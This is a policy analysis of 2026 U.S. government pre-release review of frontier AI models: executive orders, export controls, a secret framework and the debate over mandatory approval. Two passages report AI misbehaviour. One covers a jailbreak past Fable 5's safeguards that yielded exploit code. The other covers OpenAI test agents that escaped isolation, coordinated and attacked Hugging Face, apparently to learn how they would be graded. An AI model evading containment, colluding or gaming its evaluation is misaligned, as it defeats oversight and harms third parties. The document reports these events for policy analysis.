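That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. In section 5, Trump preserved all the powers agencies already have under other laws and added that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. So if officials blocked a developer's model under some other law, the developer could not get a judge to overrule them by citing the disclaimer.

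### The 30 days, and how the three proposals compare

The order allows access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Fortune (2026) instead described it as access up to 30 days before "broader release", and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) as access 30 days "before release".

Suppose Heron's developer plans to give a new version to partners on 1 September and to sell it from 1 October. Under the June order, the government could get access as early as 2 August, 30 days before the partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, so access could have begun on 3 June. If the 30 days were instead counted back from the public release, officials would first see the model on 1 September, the same day as the partners.

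The Humans First letter set no clock.

| | Humans First letter | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, for potentially dangerous frontier systems | No | No |
| Risks covered | Bioweapons, critical infrastructure, financial markets, elections and others | Cyber abilities | Cyber abilities |
| Length of review | No limit stated | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
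| Power to block release | Yes | None | None |
| Earliest government access if partners get the model on 1 September | Not stated | 3 June | 2 August |

Both 30 and 90 days are maximums. Under the 30-day limit, officials can ask for less within the published terms, but they are more likely to test something close to the finished product.

The signatories care more about the order's narrow range of risks than about the lost 60 days. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. Its developer could still show it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, under agreements that predate the order.

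### First reactions

Humans First welcomed the order, while David Sacks stressed that it ruled out licensing, and both could find support in section 3. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Trump rejected an "FDA for AI" while building much of what one would need, above all a government test for when a model has become dangerous. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise told clients that the arrangement was "voluntary in form" but created significant institutions.

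Sacks had feared that a later administration would build on such a system. Supporters of approval could value the order for the same reason, even though it did not include approval.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, praised the administration's AI security measures in June but pointed to a gap. It argued that the world's best models are ones that the leading companies have just finished training and that few outsiders know about. The review depends on a planned release to partners, so the 30 days might never begin if a company kept such a model for its own use. The Humans First signatories had also warned about companies' own use of dangerous systems.

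In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's review rules, describes the incident. A review shortly before release can come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

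Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

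Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get past those protections. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Protect Democracy says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

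Anthropic objected that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that withdrawing models on such grounds would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

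If those tests are right, the withdrawal barely hindered attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although it also said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extremely strong. Officials had a harder decision on 12 June, before those tests, because they knew that one method worked and may not have known what else it could unlock. Anthropic thought that somebody would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

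The two sides had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on added ability. A jailbreak would score high on all four measures if it were a single sentence, widely shared online, that got Heron into any water utility in the country. Such a scale would give officials and companies a common basis for arguing about a release, but it would not settle who gets to stop one.

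The legal basis was also unusual. Export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the rules a "strained fit" for this case, partly because the Commerce Department had said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In May 2025, the department had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

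Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem, the government would lift the control and Fable would go "back into general release" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). This process was close to the licensing he opposed, because Fable would stay off the market until Anthropic satisfied officials.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and both models returned on 1 July.

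Anthropic also promised the government wider early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work it had done with the government for nearly two years. But Anthropic announced the promises together with the models' return, so it is hard to tell how much it would have volunteered otherwise.

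### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted it to go only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. In the spring, officials had reportedly stopped Anthropic from widening access to the first Mythos model, but Anthropic had already chosen to limit that launch.

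OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. It said it had acted at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept useful tools from customers and people defending computer networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, began his announcement with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

The delay was short. Citing Axios, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI scheduled the launch for Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had hoped to wait a couple of weeks.

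The June order does not cover the period in which this delay fell. Section 3 covers the government's access to a model before other partners get it, and the choice of those partners. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and officials were holding up its release to everyone else. A reader who mistakes the 30-day limit for a review period just before public release could see the delay as an ordinary use of the order.

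No law required OpenAI to agree, but it could have sincerely wanted to cooperate and still had good reason to fear refusing. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. The same source said that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, and that this was simply what now happened with models "of that caliber". But OpenAI had also just watched a competitor lose its newest products in an evening. Lutnick spoke to Altman about the model that week and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" it, in Axios' words.

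### The framework that companies can read and the public can't

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. An unnamed official told reporters on 3 August that something being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, and no other companies got to see it.

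People briefed on those meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies therefore can't be sure whether "national security risks" includes bioweapons as well as hacking, which would make the framework broader than the cyber threshold in the order.

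The framework excludes open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights and run them, and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. This is partly realistic, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but the inability to recall it is also the best reason to test an open model before release. If somebody found Heron's trick in October, the developer of a closed Heron could fix it or cut off its users, whereas people who had already downloaded an open Heron could keep using the version they had. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, took part in the August meetings, though the reports don't establish that they influenced the exclusion.

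During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees. Axios does not specify whether those employees are the government's or the developer's. Limits on government staff would protect the developer's secrets, while limits on the developer's own staff would begin to control the internal use that had worried the Humans First signatories.

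Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. Testers would then learn more about what customers will get, but they would have less time to get problems fixed and would learn little about what the company had been doing with earlier versions.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in" it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold,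 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

A columnist at Semafor gave a less sinister explanation for the secrecy. He thought that officials did not yet have much of a method to hide, and compared the state of AI testing to aviation in the 1920s. But he agreed that secret tests inspire little confidence, and pointed out that nobody approves medicines or checks the safety of cars in secret. His explanation is plausible for a framework that agencies wrote in 60 days, and it is a reason for modest expectations about the contents, but it hardly explains why the public should not see them.

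### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan group that opposes the growth of authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that frontier models should be rigorously tested, but that Americans should not have to trust the administration to be fair, because it has favoured some companies and punished others.

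The group asked for the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the terms for joining the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for the classified tests, so the best argument for secrecy does not apply. The government can publish the rules for testing without disclosing the tests.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement between the two sides.

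Even the government's list of what it was withholding reveals a little about how the system works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the list by a small news site, describes three kinds of record:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the government withheld it under the exemption for national security, which applies only to classified information. That is hard to square with the official's remark in August, unless somebody had classified the document since then or part of it was classified all along.
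- For the legal authority, the government pointed to a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May. Officials were evidently at work on a new version three days after Trump had called off the signing. A draft order is an odd answer to the question of which law authorises the programme, because an order needs a legal basis of its own.
- The other 28 records, almost all of them emails, told AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

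The dates of the emails show that officials began clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished, while OpenAI was preparing its preview and Anthropic was waiting to restore Mythos 5. They were still doing so six weeks after it was finished. Trump's order had described the selection of partners as collaboration. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it, which suggests that companies propose customers and officials decide which of them may go first.

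The government has a better case for withholding its partners' names than for withholding the criteria used to choose them. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies, and customer lists are commercially valuable. But officials could publish the criteria without naming any partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November.

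### Does the government now approve models in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes that the administration now sets the standards for frontier models, decides who gets them early and determines when companies may release them. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed companies what could happen to them, OpenAI then agreed to wait, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 "the green light".

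Some on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI began its preview, argues that the two cases confirmed that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary preapproval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's habit of intervening company by company without clear rules "shadow AI policy."

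The case is strong when applied to the two companies in June and July. OpenAI waited for clearance, and the directive to Anthropic had shown that officials could impose something very like a penalty for releasing a model without a licence. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the order cites no statute that could support compulsory permits, and argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without such a statute. But a company may prefer to delay a product by two weeks rather than spend months in litigation, even if it expects to win.

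There is less evidence that a settled approval system exists. Both interventions came before the framework was finished, and each ended within three weeks. The emails through September indicate that officials kept clearing partners, but not that they stopped any model from reaching the public. Companies with less advanced systems and makers of open models appear likely to fall outside the framework. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects safety directly, because the British AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the institute counts as an ordinary trusted partner, it may now have to wait until the American review is over.

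Conner worries mainly about abuse. He imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but because the rules and the partners' names are secret, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

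He wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model. He thinks Congress may need to let a president restrict one temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic has asked for something similar. On that point, he and Anthropic are closer to the Humans First signatories than to Sacks.

The signatories had asked for approval partly because they thought the AI companies were accountable to no one. The arrangement that followed let officials delay the most powerful models, as the signatories wanted. But voters, most of the industry and the signatories could not read its rules, which were available to the participating companies.

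## Would mandatory government approval be lawful, and would it work?

President Trump probably could not have met the Humans First signatories' demand by executive order, because a rule that keeps a model off the market until officials permit its release would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Congress could probably write a law that would survive in court, but the law would have to keep reviews short and limit the grounds for refusal. Even a good law would not prevent harm that a model does before its developer tries to release it, as happened in July 2026.

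### Could a president order it?

Ten days before the letter, Ball, the former White House adviser, and Frazier, a law professor, looked for a law that would let the president make developers submit their models for vetting, and found no clear authority (*Kicking the Tires*, 2026). They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject stretching either law that far.

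Ball and Frazier gave more attention to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that industry supplies what the country needs for its defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, notes that President Biden relied on it in 2023 for his rules on AI testing and reporting. The act lets a president give defence contracts priority, subsidise the production of critical goods and collect information from companies. The last power comes closest to vetting, but officials normally use it to inspect a company's records for weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier doubted that it could force a developer to hand over a model. Even if it could, a power to collect information would not let the government keep Heron, the hypothetical model that can be tricked into breaking into water utilities, off the market.

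Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that "Congress must act", which is more telling because they think approval is a sound policy. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan that pushed power companies away from coal. Deciding which AI models may go on sale would surely qualify. No existing agency has that job. NIST, which houses the testing body CAISI, can write standards but can't punish a company for ignoring them.

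The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had been more optimistic. Its memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) listed the Defense Production Act, the emergency powers law, export rules and conditions on federal funding among the promising options. The two views are partly compatible, because oversight includes reports and tests as well as approval. According to Mark and Scher, nobody challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it. A future president might therefore be able to require tests without a court challenge, but forbidding a release would invite a lawsuit from a company with a great deal to lose.

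### Export controls and government contracts

The administration came closest to forbidding a release in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the legal basis was plausible but stretched. Export rules fit a model's weights best, since the weights are the technology itself, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad uses the model. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Its members evidently thought the existing rules did not cover such use.

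Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic four days after the company received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted access for foreign nationals from every country. The department could argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though an engineer can reconstruct the original code from it, given enough time. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

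Even if the courts accepted the department's reading, export controls would be a poor substitute for approval because they apply only to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could keep selling Heron to Americans, including criminals.

A president has firmer legal ground when using government contracts, because the government can choose what it buys. It could refuse to do business with any developer that released a model without approval. This would put pressure on developers but would not ban unapproved releases, since a company that earned most of its money from consumers could still decide to go without federal customers. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that Trump's June order does not specify what happens to companies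 that stay out of the voluntary review, which leaves agencies room to create such incentives.

If Congress did act, it would also need to speed up the agency's work. Ordinarily the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and a final White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. By then the agency could be finishing tests for models that developers had already replaced. Mark and Scher advise Congress to exempt the agency from the White House reviews, and say it could waive the comment period too.

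### The free speech objection

Opponents also argue that mandatory approval would violate the First Amendment. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) compares AI models to software, publishing and speech, and says that the United States has long refused to require permission to publish. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint. For example, a libel victim can sue after publication, but officials don't review the article beforehand.

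Courts tolerate licensing more than outright bans on publication. According to Mark and Scher, courts can uphold a licensing system that affects speech if it has clear standards, requires quick decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. The framework the administration wrote after the June order is formally voluntary, so it does not have to pass that test. If Congress made it compulsory without changing it, its secrecy would be an obvious problem.

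It isn't settled whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the training code that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. It probably also protects what people write with a model's help. The legal standard would then depend largely on what officials test. If they test whether Heron can get into a water utility's controls, they are looking mainly at conduct, and the government would need to show an important interest. If they test whether Heron will explain how to make a pathogen, they are judging text, and the government might have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. It could meet that standard for bioweapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, because even peaceful help could free up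 the groups' resources for violence.

A law that addressed the signatories' concern about elections by holding back models that produce political falsehoods would be the easiest to challenge, since Mark and Scher found no precedent for restricting speech because it is misinformation. A law limited to weapons and hacking would have a better chance of surviving a challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That seems sensible, since the protections would also help developers in disputes unrelated to speech.

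### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Supporters of mandatory approval usually point to industries that already require it. Mark and Scher describe what regulators check in those industries, and Castro says how long approval takes for aircraft.

| Product | What officials check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The design, then the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it | Five to nine years |
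| Medicine | Laboratory studies and trials on people, then side effects after sale | About ten months for a standard application, after years of trials |
| Nuclear reactor | Plans for construction, then readiness to operate, including features that prevent accidents | 18 months under a deadline that Trump ordered in 2025 |

None of these timetables would suit a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months. A review would have to be finished within weeks. Ball and Frazier suggested two or three weeks for their voluntary version.

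AI models also differ from drugs. A drug has fixed chemical properties, as Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. A model's behaviour depends on what people ask it, and they can ask it almost anything. Lyons thinks certifying a model as safe would therefore give a false sense of security. He is right that no test could prove Heron safe. But testers who watch it break into a copy of a water utility's network have learned that it has a dangerous ability, and they can learn this without predicting everything else it might do. Approval could mean only that officials looked for certain dangerous abilities and did not find them.

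A pharmaceutical company also sells the same pill for years, while Heron's developer might change the model every week. If every update needed approval, repairs to the model's safeguards would have to wait. If updates needed no approval, the developer could get a modest version approved and add dangerous abilities later. Aviation regulators face a similar problem and treat major design changes differently from minor ones. An AI regulator could do the same, but a developer can't always tell in advance which changes will matter. The developer would therefore have to keep testing between reviews.

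The letter's comparison with nuclear materials is weaker still, because enriched uranium is difficult to make and can't be sent over the internet. A regulator can take a medicine off the shelves, but a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Any examination therefore has to happen before publication.

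### Delay, and the race with China

Many conservatives dislike the comparison with the FDA because they dislike the FDA. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that waiting for officials had held back promising medicines and would hold back AI too. Castro adds that American companies would bear the burden while foreign competitors faced fewer constraints. There is some evidence for this from June, when Anthropic's newest models were offline. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says the shutdown hurt people defending computer networks while Chinese competitors gained ground.

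Congress could limit the delay by letting a developer go ahead unless officials objected within, say, three weeks. Developers would still have to wait three weeks for each model, but that is much shorter than the open-ended wait that critics describe. The review would protect the public only if the testers had enough staff to finish in time.

It is also not clear that mandatory approval would make the United States fall behind China in AI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that the Chinese government can already veto the AI products its citizens use, and that the U.S. government could come to resemble it. This is a reasonable warning about political power, but it also means that the Chinese developers whom Americans fear are competing under a stricter system than the one the letter's signatories proposed. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser likewise argue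 in Lawfare that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

### Large firms and small ones

Lyons worries that mandatory approval would protect the companies it is meant to restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can, and he recalls that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023. Exempting small developers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, would remove most of this problem, because a company that spends enough on computing to pass the group's $100 million threshold can afford some testing.

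Large firms also have advantages besides money. When Trump signed the June order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that even a voluntary review, with classified tests, could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents. A newcomer that had just crossed the threshold would be dealing with officials its larger competitors had known for years, so published standards would help it more than a lower fee.

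### Political retaliation

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government dislikes. He says that the FDA has sometimes ordered extra drug reviews for political reasons, and that the temptation would be greater with a product people use to express themselves. In May, Castro pointed out that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could hold up all the company's releases. A month later, the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out.

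Hegseth's reaction doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted out of spite. Officials had received a report of a real weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit a launch, though they had no such quarrel with that company. But outsiders could not easily check the officials' reasons, which is a serious fault in any system that can stop a company from selling its main product.

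Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. An agency acting under a statute has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He wants Congress to write a law with clear limits, as does the left-leaning Center for American Progress, which fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of its release.

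The James Madison Institute observes that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. No law would remove this danger completely, because officials may never have to refuse anything, and a company that gives in quietly leaves no decision for a court to review. This seems the most serious objection to mandatory approval, and it is a good reason to make officials act within a deadline and prove their case, and to keep political content out of the tests. But the informal system has the same danger and fewer limits, so the objection is a poor reason to prefer it.

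### Would it make anyone safer?

Lyons thinks reputation, commercial interest and the threat of lawsuits will usually make companies restrain themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This argument is least reassuring when a company could never pay for the damage it caused. A lawsuit would come too late to help residents if criminals used Heron to shut down the water supply of several cities.

Castro points out that hackers already exploit old, badly maintained systems without help from advanced AI, so he would focus on repairing those systems and giving CAISI more money. Few people on either side would object to that, though early tests would still help show which repairs were most urgent.

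Mandatory approval can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model with the same abilities, which Americans could then download. At best, it delays access to those abilities. If David Sacks was right in May that foreign models were about six months behind, that delay is now over for abilities like those of Mythos, though a more capable American model may start another. Officials would have wasted most of the delay if they used it only to decide whether to approve Heron and not to warn the utilities.

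Ball and Frazier's voluntary plan concentrates on that second job. CAISI would test a model two or three weeks before release and tell CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, what it found. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently, the agency could use an existing emergency fund to help states, local governments and businesses strengthen their defences. The plan needs no new law, but a developer could decline to take part.

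An earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), would have private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that chose to join. In return, the law would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is hard to reconcile with Lyons's argument, which relies on such lawsuits. The exchange could still be good for the public if the certifiers were strict, but if they competed for customers by being lenient, the public would lose the protection of both lawsuits and certification.

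Doing nothing also has risks. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government turns to emergency export controls and private pressure when something goes wrong because it has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedies. Without a planned system, the result may be another sudden shutdown.

### What a workable system might look like

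Americans for Responsible Innovation's 11 May letter to Trump is a more useful starting point than the Humans First letter because it answers most of the practical questions. Its spending and revenue thresholds determine which developers the rules would cover.

Reviewers would look at a model's ability to hack and to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group also suggested considering whether a model can cause harm on its own initiative, evade human oversight, copy itself, carry out AI research or manipulate people. Reviewing models for manipulation would bring back the free speech problem. CAISI would at least advise on the methods until Congress created a dedicated agency. The national laboratories, many of which already research cybersecurity, could also help.

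Enforcement would come in two stages. First, the president would make federal contracts depend on a completed evaluation and a "greenlight for release", and would use the Defense Production Act to require reports on cyber and weapons risks. Later, Congress would put the system into law and create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies.

In the first stage, testers who found Heron's trick could withhold the greenlight, but the developer could still sell Heron to the public if it was willing to lose its federal customers. The Humans First signatories wanted more than that, but it is about as much as a president could safely do alone. Even the compulsory reports might exceed the president's authority if Ball and Frazier are right about the Defense Production Act.

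To guard against retaliation, the group proposed that reviewers stand aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That rule would have barred Pentagon staff from reviewing Anthropic's models, but not staff from the Commerce Department, which sent the June directive. The group also wanted audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and a public catalogue of test methods and findings that left out trade secrets and dangerous details.

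The letter doesn't set a deadline for the review, a pass mark or a right of appeal. Courts look for much the same safeguards in licensing systems that affect speech, so Congress would have to add them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, later guidance from Americans for Responsible Innovation, insists that the government set mandatory standards, partly because developers had gone back on their own safety commitments. It would be odd to make companies follow published rules without also setting rules for the officials who review them.

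### Is release the right checkpoint?

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most concerning risks come from how developers use their models internally. She said extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would keep outside experts from accessing the models for longer.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports her. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were after the test answers, but METR concluded that they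 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade them.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI tools. They described those tools as often unreliable, and the numbers are approximate. But nobody disputes that the harm happened during a test. OpenAI was running several models in the test, including an internal model and a version of GPT-5.6, which the White House cleared for public launch that same week. The government's review had not kept the GPT-5.6 version out of the test, and OpenAI had no duty to show the internal model to anyone.

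A compulsory approval system would also require more tests of this kind, because officials can't find out whether a model can hack well without letting it try. If the law had no rules for containing models during tests, it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

On 30 July, before METR had reported, fifteen people sent Trump a letter about the incident, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included Brendan Steinhauser, who had also signed the Humans First letter, and a representative of the Future of Life Institute. They called the break-in a "warning shot", credited OpenAI with reporting it diligently, and asked for a government investigation with independent auditors. They also wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their internal models' abilities, their tests and their incidents. They still asked for evaluation before deployment and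 oversight of risky releases, but did not ask outright for government approval of each model.

Others made similar proposals. In the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads the institute's work on American law, calls for compulsory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents, because voluntary reports have proved insufficient. METR asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already described checks before release as "necessary but insufficient" in May, after unauthorised users got into Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public.

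The comparison with medicines helps more here than it did for release. The FDA oversees a drug's trials as well as its sale, because an experimental drug can hurt the people who take it. Mark and Scher suggest a similar series of stages for AI. Heron's developer would contact officials in March, when it finished training, and show that it could contain the model before starting any hacking tests. It would report whatever went wrong, and permission to sell would come last.

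That would involve officials in a company's work much earlier, and the industry would probably resist it more than a three-week review. But a rule about containing a model during tests doesn't stop anyone from publishing anything, so it should be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than the approval the signatories asked for.

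## How did other Republicans respond?

Few elected Republicans went as far as the Humans First signatories. Some wanted mandatory testing, some wanted to widen the voluntary review, and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. Not all of them were responding to the letter, since Senator Josh Hawley had introduced his testing bill more than seven months earlier and Senator Jim Banks had written to the administration about vetting two days earlier.

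| Position | Republican | View | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory evaluation | Josh Hawley, senator for Missouri | September 2026: Congress should vote on compulsory federal testing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
| Voluntary testing that widens over time | Jim Banks, senator for Indiana | June 2026: tests should also look for AI that can improve itself | Letters to officials |
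| | Ted Budd, senator for North Carolina | June 2026: CAISI should keep testing models and publish more of its results | Letter to officials |
| No new requirement | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | September 2026: companies can "self-regulate" | None |
| | Ted Cruz, senator for Texas | September 2026: companies that ask for regulation seem to want protection from competitors | SANDBOX Act, though he was also negotiating a safety bill |

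### Hawley's testing bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 September 2025. At the time, the White House was warning that regulation could hold back innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data and weights if asked. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the company, including early partners and people who download an open model.

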